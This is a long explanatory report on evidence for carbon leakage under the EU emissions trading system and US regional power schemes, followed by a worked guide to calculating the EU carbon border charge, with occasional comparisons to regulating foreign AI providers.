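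Regulated firms could also outsource by buying a carbon-intensive input from an independent supplier abroad. A cement maker, for example, might shut its kiln and import clinker. Its own emissions would fall sharply, and the foreign supplier's would not appear in its accounts, so company emissions data would show this leakage as a reduction.

However, outsourcing should also show up elsewhere in a firm's accounts, because a firm that buys in what it used to make adds less value and probably employs fewer people. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report that Colmer and others (2020) used official data on French manufacturers and found that regulated firms cut their emissions by 8% to 12% in Phase 2 compared with unregulated ones. Neither employment nor value added fell. This makes large-scale outsourcing unlikely, though a firm could replace one dirty input without much effect on either figure.

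Another study led by Dechezleprêtre (2020) tested for outsourcing more directly, using official data from France, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. It estimated that the ETS cut emissions by about 10%. It also found no effect of the ETS on the value or carbon content of regulated companies' total imports of intermediate goods (materials and parts used to make other things). This is probably the best evidence against outsourcing, because it covers the regulated firms' own purchases.

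Chen and colleagues pooled four studies of emissions shifting within firms and found an average effect of 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.10. This average is of limited use for Europe because it combines systems with opposite results, and leakage in one country can be offset by spillovers of clean technology in another. Two studies of China's regional pilot schemes found that regulated firms had shifted emissions to unregulated sister firms. In Japan, companies under the Tokyo and Saitama schemes cut emissions at their unregulated sites too.

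### Investment abroad

Koch and Basse Mama (2019) studied German multinationals from 1999 to 2013 and asked whether the ETS had led them to invest more outside the system. Other researchers describe the result differently. Kuusi and Wang report that the overall effects were very small and not statistically significant. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues say there was evidence of more investment abroad, concentrated in a small group of firms. Chen and colleagues count the study as evidence of investment leakage.

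These descriptions are compatible if most firms did nothing and a few moved. The amount of carbon leakage depends on which firms moved. According to Kuusi and Wang, they were not heavy emitters and were not in the energy-intensive industries that the ETS targets. They also had relatively little capital tied up in plant, which would have made moving cheaper. A German firm that opens a light assembly plant in Turkey, for example, moves investment and perhaps jobs abroad, but very few emissions.

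Borghesi, Franco and Marin (2020) studied Italian manufacturers. Chen and colleagues call them French, but the study's title and the other researchers who cite it say Italian. The ETS had a weak effect on the number of new subsidiaries these firms opened abroad, and a larger effect on how much their foreign subsidiaries produced. Both effects were strongest in industries that trade a lot. This suggests that firms are more likely to expand a factory they already own than to build a new one, so counting only new factories would miss most of the movement of production abroad.

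The Italian result is hard to reconcile with the study of multinationals' emissions, since more production abroad should normally mean more emissions abroad. The results may differ because the emissions study covered different firms, which were very large, with an average turnover of about €13 billion. The extra production could also have come from fairly clean industries, as with the German firms.

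For investment as a whole, Chen and colleagues pooled 25 estimates from four studies. The average effect is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 1.59. Unlike the other two pooled effects, it is clearly above zero, and they conclude that competitiveness leakage occurs mainly through investment.

The figure of 1.07 combines studies that measure the number or value of investments in places with and without an emissions trading system, so it is not a leakage rate of 107%. The article does not state a unit for it. It could be a proportional change, as in the trade results, which would mean that foreign investment roughly doubled, or a count, which would mean that each regulated firm made about one extra investment. Neither would measure emissions. A firm with one foreign subsidiary doubles its number by opening a second, even if the second is a sales office.

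The figure also combines European and Chinese evidence. China's pilot schemes covered individual cities and provinces, and firms responded within about three years to an average price of only about $5 a tonne. They directed some new investment abroad and some to other parts of China. Moving to a neighbouring province is much easier than leaving the EU, because the national laws are the same and the customers often are too. The Chinese results are therefore weak evidence of how much investment European firms would move out of the EU, although they show that investment can respond quickly to a low carbon price.

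More recent European evidence suggests some leakage. *The pollution haven effect and investment leakage* (2022) examined how multinationals' foreign investment projects under Phase 3 of the ETS related to each firm's carbon inefficiency and the regulatory pressure it faced. It reported that firms were investing in countries with laxer rules, which could lead to carbon leakage, and noted that this contradicted research on the earlier phases. However, it measured investment rather than emissions, so it does not show how many tonnes of emissions moved.

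### Gaps in the record

All of these European data end by 2020, and the carbon price later rose to several times its average in the studies. In the multinationals study, that average was about €10 a tonne, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues limit their conclusion to "modest differences in carbon prices". A steelmaker that emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel would face a cost of €20 per tonne of steel at that price, before free allowances, and €160 at a carbon price of €80. There is no good reason to assume that its response would grow in proportion to the cost, since it might absorb €20 but close a furnace at €160.

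Free allocation also makes leakage hard to measure, because most exposed firms did not pay even the low price on most of their emissions. Ulmer (2021), in a working paper that Kuusi and Wang describe, addressed this by comparing industries that only just qualified for free allowances at the start of Phase 3 with industries that only just missed out. The free allowances had made no great difference to trade. That is mildly reassuring about leakage without free allocation, but an allowance was then worth only a few euros, so firms that missed out did not lose much. Providers under an AI suspension would have nothing comparable to free allowances, so the European results are a poor guide to how many of their customers would leave.

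These methods miss almost all leakage through fuel prices. Suppose the ETS lowers the world price of coal, and factories outside Europe burn 2% more of it as a result. Emissions would rise by 2% at the foreign plants of both regulated and unregulated multinationals, so a researcher comparing the two groups would find no leakage. The comparison group has to be unaffected by the policy, and no group is when the fuel market is global. Chen and colleagues cite Caron for the point that statistical studies of this kind cannot estimate leakage across the whole economy. The results of such studies are not directly comparable with a model's leakage rate, which may include leakage through fuel prices.

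The multinationals study also does not measure sales lost to independent foreign rivals. If a German steelmaker loses an order to an Indian company, its domestic emissions fall, but its foreign plants emit no more than before. The trade studies would include the lost order, but only as part of a trade flow worth billions of euros.

The slow loss of plants is harder still to measure. If a steel company decides in 2012 not to replace a European furnace that will run until 2025, its output, emissions and exports look normal until then. Its investment abroad may look normal too, if it only enlarges a plant it would have built in India anyway. By the time the furnace closes, energy prices, demand and trade policy will also have changed.

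According to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, Martin and others (2014) interviewed managers at about 800 manufacturing firms in six EU countries about such plans in advance. Regulated firms were more likely than others to say that future carbon pricing would make them consider shrinking their European operations by up to 10%. Like the industry forecasts of 2008, these answers came from people who stood to gain from free allowances, and saying they would consider a cut did not commit the firms to making one.

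## Explaining why leakage differed between industry and electricity

Carbon pricing led to little leakage through trade from European industry, but power generation in parts of the United States moved across state lines within a few years of carbon pricing. Economists attribute the small European effects to free allowances, low carbon prices, transport costs, the cost of relocating plants, and firms' ability to pass costs on to customers. Each explanation has some support, but none fully accounts for the small effects on its own.

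### Free allowances

Free allowances gave firms a strong reason to keep a plant open but a weaker reason to maintain its output. In Phase 3, the EU based the allowances on a plant's past output and reduced them only if production fell by at least half, as Martin, Muûls and colleagues explain in *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk* (2014).

Suppose a steelworks receives 2 million free allowances a year, worth €10 each. If it closes, it loses €20 million a year, so free allocation gives it a reason to stay open. But if it loses an order that would have caused 10,000 tonnes of emissions, it can sell 10,000 spare allowances for €100,000. Free allocation can therefore explain why the steelworks kept its customers only if its managers ignored the value of allowances they hadn't paid for.

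In interviews with managers at 761 firms in 2009, Martin and colleagues asked whether carbon pricing would force the firm to outsource production or close the site. Interviewers scored the answers from 1 (no harm) to 5 (complete closure), with 3 for a loss of at least 10% of production or jobs. The managers didn't know about the scoring. Firms in the ETS averaged 2.14 and other firms 1.49. There was no industry in which the average firm expected to close.

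That question assumed no free allowances. The interviewers then asked what would change if free allowances covered 80% of the firm's emissions, and most firms said nothing would change.

The researchers converted the scores into probabilities of relocation and multiplied these by each firm's emissions to estimate the emissions at risk. They then worked out which firms should receive free allowances to minimize that risk. Firms that would stay without them or leave even with them should get none. The table compares this ideal with the EU's actual rules. Figures are percentages of the emissions of the ETS firms in the sample.

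| | Allocation by past emissions (Phase 2) | Allocation by benchmark (Phase 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions covered by free allowances | 100% | 52.3% |
| Emissions at risk of moving abroad | 15.7% | 22.8% |
| Emissions at risk if the same allowances went where they reduced risk most | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Free allowances needed to keep the risk at its actual level | 24.5% | 13.0% |

On these estimates, cutting free allowances by about half raises the share of emissions at risk by 7 percentage points, so free allocation prevented some relocation. But the EU could have prevented as much with far fewer allowances. In an earlier working paper, Martin and colleagues estimated the overcompensation at about €6.7 billion a year. Much of the waste arose because a sector counted as exposed if its trade with countries outside the EU exceeded 30% of its market, even if carbon costs hardly affected it.

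The conversion into probabilities is rough. A score of 3 meant losing at least a tenth of production or jobs, but the conversion treats it as a 10% chance that the whole firm leaves. The scores themselves look more reliable. Martin and colleagues checked them against more than 460,000 annual company records and found that when energy became more expensive at home than abroad, employment did worse in high-scoring sectors than in others.

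Some other trading systems, including California's, tie industry's free allowances to current output. A factory in these systems receives fewer allowances when it produces less, so it has a reason to maintain output as well as to stay open. In the modelling studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, subsidies of this kind lowered the leakage rate by about 6.5 percentage points, but few estimates included them and the result is not statistically significant.

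### Low carbon prices

The low carbon price is an obvious explanation, since a steelmaker has little reason to leave over a few euros a tonne, but modelling results point the other way. Chen and colleagues found a weak link in models between higher carbon prices and lower leakage, with the leakage rate falling by about 0.2 percentage points for each extra dollar. A price $50 higher would therefore go with a rate about 10 points lower, which is not trivial. They suggest that a high price may push firms towards cleaner production.

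This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because a leakage rate is a ratio. Suppose the rate is 15% at any carbon price. A low price that cuts domestic emissions by 10 million tonnes then adds 1.5 million tonnes abroad, and a high price that cuts them by 40 million adds 6 million. Researchers who study trade look for the extra tonnes or imports, and 1.5 million tonnes is much easier to miss than 6 million. Low prices could therefore explain why they found so little, even if the rate was no lower than the models predicted.

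China's pilot schemes are a better counterexample. Firms there moved investment at an average price of about $5 a tonne, so a low price doesn't guarantee that investment will stay. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that countries which use energy and carbon inefficiently respond more strongly to a carbon price. Firms may also have been reacting to the price they expected in ten years, which matters more than the current price when choosing a factory site.

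### Transport costs and fixed plant

Transport costs protect a domestic producer up to a certain carbon price. The hypothetical kiln emits 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker, and its foreign rival pays €30 a tonne for delivery, so the kiln remains cheaper until the carbon price reaches €37.50. Transport costs could have protected many cement makers at the carbon prices of 2005 to 2020, even without free allowances, but they would not at €80.

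Transport costs explain the absence of leakage less well for steel, which is worth more per tonne and so can be shipped further. If they were the main protection, leakage should have appeared in steel before cement, but the study of both industries found none in either. Few studies test the explanation directly. Chen and colleagues report criticism that the measures governments use to identify exposed sectors often ignore transport costs.

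Fixed plant slows leakage because an owner who has paid for a furnace will usually run it as long as it covers its operating costs. The German multinationals that invested abroad in response to the ETS had little capital tied up in plant, which fits this explanation.

But other research in Chen and colleagues' review found a stronger response in carbon-intensive industries, which tend to have a lot of fixed plant. One study of cross-border mergers and acquisitions found that investors avoided places with emissions trading, particularly in carbon-intensive sectors. Buying an existing factory abroad is a quick way to avoid the cost of building one. Fixed plant is therefore probably a better explanation for why little industry moved in the first fifteen years than a guide to what will happen when European furnaces need replacing.

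### Passing costs on to customers

If a carbon price adds €20 to the cost of a tonne of steel and the steelmaker raises its price by €15, it has passed on 75% of the added cost. Eurofer said in 2007 that steelmakers couldn't pass on their carbon costs. In *Ex-post investigation of cost pass-through in the EU ETS*, Schep, Korteland and colleagues estimated pass-through for products in six sectors and found that it was significant for several, particularly in cement, iron and steel, and refining. The rates seemed to depend mainly on market power and exposure to international competition.

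This is consistent with the managers' interviews, in which firms that could pass on more of their costs, or had fewer competitors outside the EU, reported a lower risk of relocating.

Pass-through partly results from the other protections, though. A cement maker can raise its price only while foreign cement is expensive to deliver. A higher price also protects profits more than sales, since some customers may still leave.

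The finding does offer some evidence of how managers treated free allowances. If cement and steel firms raised prices because of the carbon price, despite their surplus of allowances, they were probably counting the free ones as a cost. In that case they faced a disadvantage against foreign rivals, so the lack of leakage in cement and steel is more reassuring than it would be if managers had ignored the carbon price.

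### Electricity in the United States

Electricity has few of these protections. Power is identical to customers wherever it comes from, the transmission lines already exist, and a grid operator generally calls on the cheapest available plants first. If a carbon price raises the cost of power from a gas plant in California from $40 to $45 per megawatt-hour, and a plant in Arizona can deliver at $42, the operator can switch within the hour, as long as the Arizona plant has spare capacity and the line has room.

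California imports about a third of its electricity. *Leakage from Sub-national Climate Policy* (Caron, Rausch and Winchester, 2015) used a general equilibrium model to forecast the effects of the state's emissions trading system. Without restrictions on imported power, the modelled leakage rate was 45%. California's rules require importers to surrender allowances and prohibit them from redirecting existing clean power to California while dirtier power goes elsewhere. With those rules fully effective, the modelled rate was 9%.

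The working version, *Leakage from Sub-national Climate Initiatives* (2012), applied the same model to the EU. The leakage rate was 20.5% for the EU at a carbon price of $17 and 46% for California at $12, so the difference in carbon prices can't explain California's higher rate. Most of the gap came from trade. California's power plants generated 21% less, imports replaced much of the lost output, and emissions in the areas that export electricity to the state rose by an amount equal to 53% of California's cut. Emissions fell in other regions, which brought total leakage down to 46%. They fell partly because California burned less gas, which made gas cheaper relative to coal elsewhere.

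Measurements suggest that the import rules worked less well than the model assumed. Using monthly data on western power plants from 2009 to 2016, Lo Prete, Tyagi and Hohl (2018) estimated that California's policy cut gas-fired generation in the state by 14% and raised coal-fired generation in the western US by about 4%, which implies a leakage rate of about 70%. Importers may have found ways round the rules. *Leakage in California's Carbon Market* (Cullenward, 2014) describes one way they could do this, by swapping a high-emission power contract for a low-emission one. The 70% estimate comes from a single working paper, but it is far above 9%.

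The result was different in the ten north-eastern states that started the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), an emissions trading system for power plants, in 2009. According to RGGI (2007), New Jersey, Maryland and Delaware shared a grid with states outside the scheme, such as Pennsylvania and West Virginia, so they could easily import power from plants that paid nothing for carbon.

Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, found that coal-fired generation fell in the RGGI states while gas-fired generation rose in neighbouring areas, even though compliance costs were low. In a 2015 conference version, Maniloff and Fell reported that output as a share of capacity fell by 10 percentage points at RGGI's coal plants and rose at gas plants by 12 points in Pennsylvania and 6 points in Ohio.

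*Beneficial Leakage* (2015), a working paper by Fell and Maniloff, reports that about a quarter of the apparent emissions cut leaked. An earlier model, described by Caron and colleagues, had forecast leakage of 49% to 57%. Fell and Maniloff estimate that the shift to plants outside RGGI reduced the two regions' combined emissions by a further 1%, because those plants were cleaner than the ones they replaced.

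The type of plant that takes over can matter more than the amount of electricity that moves. Suppose, in round figures, that a coal plant emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a gas plant 0.4 tonnes. If 100 megawatt-hours of generation move from a coal plant inside the regulated area to a gas plant outside it, emissions fall by 100 tonnes inside and rise by 40 outside. The leakage rate is 40%, and total emissions fall by 60 tonnes. If the same amount moves from a gas plant inside to a coal plant outside, emissions fall by 40 tonnes inside and rise by 100 outside. The leakage rate is then 250%, and total emissions rise by 60 tonnes. The north-eastern shift was mostly like the coal-to-gas case, while the Californian estimate includes gas-to-coal shifts.

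Some of the north-eastern shift would have happened without RGGI. RGGI reports that average annual demand in the ten states was 16.1 million megawatt-hours lower in 2009 to 2011 than in 2006 to 2008, while generation was 19.4 million lower. Power from outside the ten states must have filled most of the 3.3 million megawatt-hour gap. But gas was getting cheaper in those years, and one study in Chen and colleagues' review attributes more of the move towards gas to fuel prices than to RGGI.

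Chen and colleagues pooled 60 estimates from four studies of the American schemes. The average effect on generation outside the regulated states is 0.22 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.46), which is not statistically significant. The effect on coal-fired generation alone is small but just significant, at 0.05 (0.00 to 0.09). For other generation, mainly gas, it is 0.39 (−0.05 to 0.83). This last effect looks much larger than the one for coal, but it varied so much between studies that the pooled estimate is uncertain.

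These figures measure changes in generation, so 0.22 doesn't mean a leakage rate of 22%. Its interval also overlaps with the one for trade in goods, where the average was 0.03. The pooled figures alone therefore don't prove that electricity leaks more than manufactured goods. Better evidence comes from the comparison within Caron and colleagues' model and from the plant records, which show which generators ran less and which ran more.

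Power lines between regions aren't enough to cause leakage either. Chen and colleagues think leakage is less likely in China's electricity trade because regulated monopolies control transmission and distribution there. American power companies, by contrast, can buy from whichever plant is cheapest.

### Conditions that favour leakage

The contrast between the two industries suggests five conditions to check before restricting any product, including an AI service. The effect of each condition depends on the others. For instance, cheap delivery would cause little leakage if every foreign plant were already at full capacity, and buyers with ten-year contracts are unlikely to switch suppliers even if the products are identical. None of these studies measures how much each condition contributes, so the checklist can help identify a risk of leakage but can't be used to predict its rate.

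| Condition that favours leakage | EU heavy industry, 2005 to 2020 | Electricity in the US schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap delivery | No for cement, more so for steel | Yes, while the lines have room |
| Spare capacity outside the regulated area | Uncertain, and new plants take years to build | Yes, at existing gas and coal plants |
| Close substitutes | Partly, depending on the product | Yes, the product is identical |
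| Low cost of switching | Sometimes for buyers, rarely for plant owners | Yes, operators can switch plants within hours |
| No compensation for staying | No, firms lost their free allowances if they closed | Largely yes in California, where power companies' free allowances depended on past emissions and sales |

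## Calculating the EU carbon border charge

The EU's carbon border charge, CBAM, is replacing European producers' free allowances as the means of preventing leakage. The main rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/956 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which the two institutions amended in October 2025. From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. Goods imported into the EU since 1 January 2026 incur a charge, but importers can't pay it until February 2027.

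Importers pay with certificates, each of which covers one tonne of emissions. The number they owe is:

certificates due = embedded emissions − free-allocation adjustment − deduction for foreign carbon price

Suppose, in round figures, that making a tonne of steel releases 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide and that the producer pays no carbon price at home. The EU benchmark is 1.4 tonnes, and EU steelworks still receive 97.5% of their benchmark allowances free. The adjustment for free allowances is then 0.975 × 1.4, or 1.365 tonnes, so the importer owes 0.635 certificates. At the third-quarter 2026 price of €82.32 per certificate, that is about €52. If EU steelworks received no free allowances, there would be no adjustment and the importer would owe 2.0 certificates, or about €165.

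### Which importers have to pay

CBAM applies to imported goods listed by customs code. The list includes basic materials such as steel and cement, electricity, and some simple metal products such as pipes, bolts and containers. It excludes scrap steel and most finished goods, such as cars. Goods from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland are exempt because producers there face the EU carbon price or one linked to it.

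An importer also owes nothing if it imports no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods in a calendar year. The limit applies to the combined weight of its steel, aluminium, cement and fertilisers, but hydrogen and electricity have no such exemption. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, supporters claim that this frees about 90% of importers from the rules. The EU sets the limit so that the charge still covers at least 99% of emissions, which is possible because a small proportion of importers account for the vast majority of emissions (Council of the European Union, 2025).

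An importer that exceeds the 50-tonne exemption pays the charge on the whole year's imports. In the example below, the 2026 charge on steel coil is about €55 a tonne, so an importer of 50 tonnes would pay nothing, while an importer of 51 tonnes would pay about €2,800. This gives importers a reason to split their purchases among several companies, so national authorities can disregard arrangements that have no genuine commercial purpose.

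An importer that expects to exceed the limit must become an authorised CBAM declarant before it brings the goods in. It applies to the authority in its member state, which checks its finances and whether it has seriously or repeatedly broken customs or tax rules. A company that has not completed two full financial years must provide a bank guarantee or an equivalent. An importer based outside the EU must use a customs representative, who takes on the same obligations. The authority can therefore bill someone within its jurisdiction, whereas a foreign producer, such as a steelworks in India, would be outside it.

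This step would be hard to copy for AI. A person who opens a foreign chatbot in a browser is not an importer in any practical sense, so a government would probably have to charge the provider, which might have no office or assets in the country. (This is an inference from how CBAM works.)

### Verified data and default values

The importer next needs to know the embedded emissions per tonne of product. In simplified form, the calculation is:

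e = (A + M) ÷ Q

A is the plant's own emissions from making the product during the year, M is the emissions embedded in the covered materials it used, and Q is its output in tonnes. M excludes materials from the EU and the exempt countries, whose makers have already faced a carbon price. For example, a steelworks might emit 1.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide while making 1 million tonnes of hot-rolled coil, a steel sheet used in products such as pipes and cars. If the iron ore pellets it bought had embedded emissions of another 0.1 million tonnes, each tonne of coil has embedded emissions of 2.0 tonnes.

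For cement and fertilisers, the calculation includes emissions from generating the electricity that the plant used, but for steel, aluminium and hydrogen it excludes them. The exclusion matters most for aluminium, because smelters use a great deal of electricity. If a smelter runs on coal power, the embedded emissions calculated under the EU's rules can be far lower than the emissions it actually causes.

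An importer that wants to use the plant's own figures must have an accredited verifier confirm them. The verifier normally visits the plant and must have reasonable assurance that the report contains no material errors. A foreign producer can also register with the Commission, arrange the verification itself and pass the results to its EU customers, which should spare it a separate inspection for each customer.

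Importers can instead use a default value. HSF Kramer notes that default values were only a fallback until the 2025 amendments, which let importers choose freely for everything except electricity. The Commission's default values cover each product and exporting country and fill about 2,400 pages. Each starts from the country's average emissions per tonne of the product. If the Commission lacks reliable national data, it uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions per tonne.

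If the default value were a plain average, importers would declare too little. Suppose a country has two steelworks of equal size, one emitting 1.6 tonnes per tonne of steel and the other 2.4, so the default is 2.0. Customers of the cleaner plant would submit its verified figure of 1.6, and customers of the dirtier one would use the default. Importers would then declare 1.8 tonnes on average, although the true average is 2.0.

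The Commission therefore adds a mark-up to the average. *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote*, published by the European steel distributors' association EUROMETAL, gives the mark-up for steel as 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. In 2026 the default would be 2.2 tonnes, and the dirtier steelworks in the example would still benefit from using it. In 2027 the default would be 2.4 tonnes and the steelworks would gain nothing. From 2028 it would do better to submit its own data.

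Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025), an entry on a Norwegian site that follows EU law, gives the Commission's reasons. The Commission wanted to avoid a sudden effect on prices, and it expected the number of verifiers to grow over the first few years. It based the size of the mark-up on how much EU plants differ from the EU average, because it struggled to check the quality of data from individual foreign plants. If foreign plants differ from one another more than European ones do, the mark-up will be too small to stop the dirtiest from paying less by using the average instead of their own emissions.

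Fertilisers have a mark-up of only 1%, according to *CBAM certificates and price*, a guide for importers on the Luxembourg government's environment portal. Fertiliser plants with above-average emissions therefore have little reason to submit their own data.

Producers could also try to hide where their materials came from. A steelworks that bought pig iron from a country with a high default value might claim not to know its origin. To discourage this, the Commission applies the default value of the highest-emitting country to any material of unknown origin.

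Default values spare importers the cost of verification, but the Commission made errors in compiling them. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026) describes a correction from July 2026, more than six months after charges began to accrue. Officials had combined the tables in a hurry and made transcription mistakes. Some values for Taiwan were wrong, and values for several other countries were missing, so importers had to use a general default at least as high as the correct one. The corrections apply retroactively, so importers may have to redo their estimates of 2026 costs.

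A government that charged foreign AI providers might borrow the pessimistic default. If a provider refused an independent evaluation, the government could charge it as though its system were among the riskier ones. That would give providers a reason to cooperate, but the government would first need a measure of risk it could apply to all of them.

### Why the charge starts low

EU steelworks still receive most of their benchmark allowances free, so a charge on all the emissions in imported steel would protect them twice. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) sets out the adjustment that prevents this. For each tonne of product it is:

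F = s × c × B

B is the CBAM benchmark, and s is the share of free allocation that remains. The correction factor, c, scales down free allowances if they would exceed the limit under the ETS cap. Luxembourg's guide gives c as 100% for 2026, so it has no effect that year.

The official benchmark for hot-rolled coil from a blast furnace is 1.370 tonnes. With 97.5% of free allocation remaining, the adjustment is 1.336 tonnes. An importer of coil with embedded emissions of 2.0 tonnes therefore owes 0.664 certificates, which cost €54.68 at the third-quarter price. This is slightly more than the €52 in the first example because the official benchmark is lower than the 1.4 tonnes used there.

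An EU steelworks with the same emissions would receive about 1.336 free allowances per tonne of coil and buy the other 0.664. At the same carbon price, it would pay as much as the importer. Without the adjustment for free allowances, the importer would pay €165 and the EU steelworks €55. The Commission's stated principle is that free allowances and CBAM together should never favour EU goods over imports, which also matters under trade law.

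The 1.370 benchmark is for importers that use default values. Importers that use verified data must calculate the adjustment stage by stage, as they do the embedded emissions. OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* explains that the benchmarks for verified data are generally lower because they leave out the materials from earlier stages, which importers add separately. The rolling stage has a benchmark of 0.044. If a tonne of coil requires 1.03 tonnes of crude steel, and the crude steel has the official blast-furnace value of 1.288, the total is 0.044 + 1.03 × 1.288, or 1.371. This is almost equal to the default benchmark, so the examples here use 1.370 for verified data too.

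The benchmark also depends on how the steel is made. A blast furnace uses coal to turn ore into iron, while a direct-reduction plant can use natural gas to make solid iron, which an electric furnace then melts. A third method melts scrap in an electric furnace. The table shows the charge an importer would pay in 2026 for steel made by each method, using official benchmarks and invented figures for embedded emissions.

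| Production method | Embedded emissions per tonne of coil | Benchmark | Certificates due | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blast furnace | 2.0 tonnes | 1.370 | 0.664 | €55 |
| Direct reduction with natural gas | 1.0 tonne | 0.481 | 0.531 | €44 |
| Scrap in an electric furnace | 0.2 tonnes | 0.072 | 0.130 | €11 |

The Commission created the middle benchmark for the border charge. Under the ETS, direct-reduced iron has the same benchmark as iron from a blast furnace. If that benchmark had applied to imports, the adjustment for gas-based steel would have exceeded its emissions in the first years, so its importers would have owed nothing. Importers of scrap-based steel, which has lower emissions, would still have owed something.

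The Commission's solution puts the charges in a sensible order but fits awkwardly with equal treatment. An EU plant making direct-reduced iron seems to receive free allowances at the higher ETS benchmark, while an importer of similar iron gets an adjustment at the lower CBAM benchmark. The Commission defends the difference by citing the polluter-pays principle and the risk of leakage from EU producers of scrap-based steel.

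Importers that use default values must also use the production method the Commission assigned to the exporting country. For steel granules, Luxembourg's guide gives a benchmark of 0.027 for Azerbaijan, which the Commission treats as a producer of scrap-based steel, and 1.288 for China, which it treats as a blast-furnace producer.

### How the charge rises to 2034

The ETS Directive, as revised in 2023, reduces the remaining share of free allocation each year until it reaches zero in 2034. The table applies these reductions to a tonne of blast-furnace coil, keeping the certificate price at €82.32, the benchmark at 1.370 and the correction factor at 100%. The last column uses an invented average of 2.0 tonnes for the exporting country and adds the mark-up for the year.

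| Year of import | Free allocation remaining | Charge if verified emissions are 1.37 tonnes | Charge if verified emissions are 2.0 tonnes | Charge with a default value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | €3 | €55 | €71 |
| 2027 | 95% | €6 | €58 | €90 |
| 2028 | 90% | €11 | €63 | €113 |
| 2029 | 77.5% | €25 | €77 | €127 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | €55 | €107 | €156 |
| 2031 | 39% | €69 | €121 | €170 |
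| 2032 | 26.5% | €83 | €135 | €184 |
| 2033 | 14% | €97 | €149 | €198 |
| 2034 | 0% | €113 | €165 | €214 |

In 2026, the charge adds almost nothing to the cost of steel from a foreign steelworks that emits no more than the benchmark. At first, it applies mainly to emissions above the benchmark, for which EU steelworks already had to buy allowances before CBAM. The charge rises slowly until 2028 and then much faster, with the largest annual increase in 2030. Import figures for 2026 and 2027 will therefore be weak evidence of how trade responds to the full charge.

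The adjustment reduces the bill without weakening the incentive to cut emissions. In every year of the table, customers of the steelworks that emits 2.0 tonnes pay €52 more than customers of the cleaner one, because each tonne of emissions above the benchmark needs a full certificate from the start. A steelworks whose customers use default values has no such incentive, since the charge is the same whatever the plant emits.

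A small mark-up has a large effect on the charge in the early years. In 2026, it raises the declared emissions by 10%, from 2.0 to 2.2 tonnes, but the adjustment stays at 1.336, so the importer's bill per tonne of coil rises by 30%, from €55 to €71. Whether verification is worthwhile depends on the quantity. It would save about €1,650 on 100 tonnes of coil, which may not cover the cost of a visit to a foreign steelworks, but about €165,000 on 10,000 tonnes.

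The EU's 2026 review of the ETS could affect the later rows. The CBAM adjustment uses the yearly factor in the ETS Directive rather than a schedule of its own. If the EU amended the directive to give its steelworks free allowances for longer, the charge on imports would automatically rise more slowly. Estimates of the cost of imports after 2026 therefore need the factor in force for the year in question.

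The benchmarks may also change. The 2026 figures are estimates because the Commission had to publish them before it had the final ETS benchmarks for 2026 to 2030. It planned to apply updated figures to goods imported from January 2027.

### Deducting carbon prices paid abroad

If a foreign steelworks has already paid for its emissions at home, charging its customers the full EU price would mean the same emissions are paid for twice. The European Commission counts about 80 carbon taxes, trading systems and similar schemes in 95 jurisdictions. These schemes covered about 28% of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025, and they differ greatly in price and in how much of the cost governments give back.

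The Commission adopted detailed rules for the deduction in November 2026. According to SteelOrbis, a steel trade publication, they recognise schemes in China, India, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and several other countries. A scheme must be mandatory and apply to goods for both export and the home market. Otherwise a government could satisfy the EU by charging only its exporters, leaving production for the home market without a carbon price.

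Only the carbon price the producer effectively paid counts, so the importer must subtract free allowances, refunds, reduced tax rates and other compensation. It then converts the remainder into certificates at the average certificate price for the year.

Suppose the producer of the coil pays €20 a tonne on all 2.0 tonnes of emissions, or €40, and certificates cost €80 on average over the year. The deduction is 40/80, or 0.5 certificates. The importer owes 0.164 certificates instead of 0.664, and the charge falls from €55 to about €14.

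If the government gives the producer free allowances for 80% of its emissions, the producer pays only €8. The deduction falls to 0.1 certificates and the charge is about €46. If the EU deducted the full carbon price instead of the amount actually paid, a government could announce a high price, return most of the money to its exporters and still remove most of the charge at the EU border.

An independent certifier must confirm the payment. Accredited CBAM verifiers can do this for 2026 and 2027, so no separate group of certifiers is needed at the start. Some carbon credits can count towards the price, but credits from international projects under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement can cover no more than 10% of the emissions reported under the foreign scheme. The limit stops producers from replacing most of their domestic carbon cost with credits that may be much cheaper.

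Importers that use verified emissions can claim either the certified price or a default carbon price that the Commission publishes for the country. Those that use default emissions can claim only the default price. The regulation allows the Commission to publish these default prices from 2027, so importers that rely on them cannot yet calculate their deduction.

The deduction also gives foreign governments a reason to introduce their own carbon prices. In the example, the steelworks pays €40 to its own government, and its EU customer's bill falls by about the same amount. A government may prefer to collect this money itself rather than have its exporters fund the EU's charge. But it would also have to charge producers for their domestic sales, so the decision is harder for a country that exports little of its steel to Europe.

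### Certificates, deadlines and penalties

The certificate price follows the price of ETS allowances at auction, so that importers and EU producers pay about the same for a tonne of emissions. For 2026 imports, the Commission sets one price per quarter. SteelOrbis reports prices of €75.36 for the first quarter, €75.28 for the second and €82.32 for the third. The charge on the coil with embedded emissions of 2.0 tonnes would have been €50.00 if it was imported in June and €54.68 if it was imported in July.

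The Commission publishes each price only after the quarter has ended, so an importer who signs a contract in July has to guess the charge. From 2027, the price will change weekly. Importers will be able to buy certificates throughout the year, but they will still bear the risk that the price rises before they buy.

The first payments are due in 2027. The dates below come from the regulation and from summaries of the Commission's guidance by SteelOrbis.

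| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 January | The Commission is due to publish the price for the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| 1 February | Sales of certificates begin |
| 31 March | Importers must hold certificates for at least half of their first-quarter emissions |
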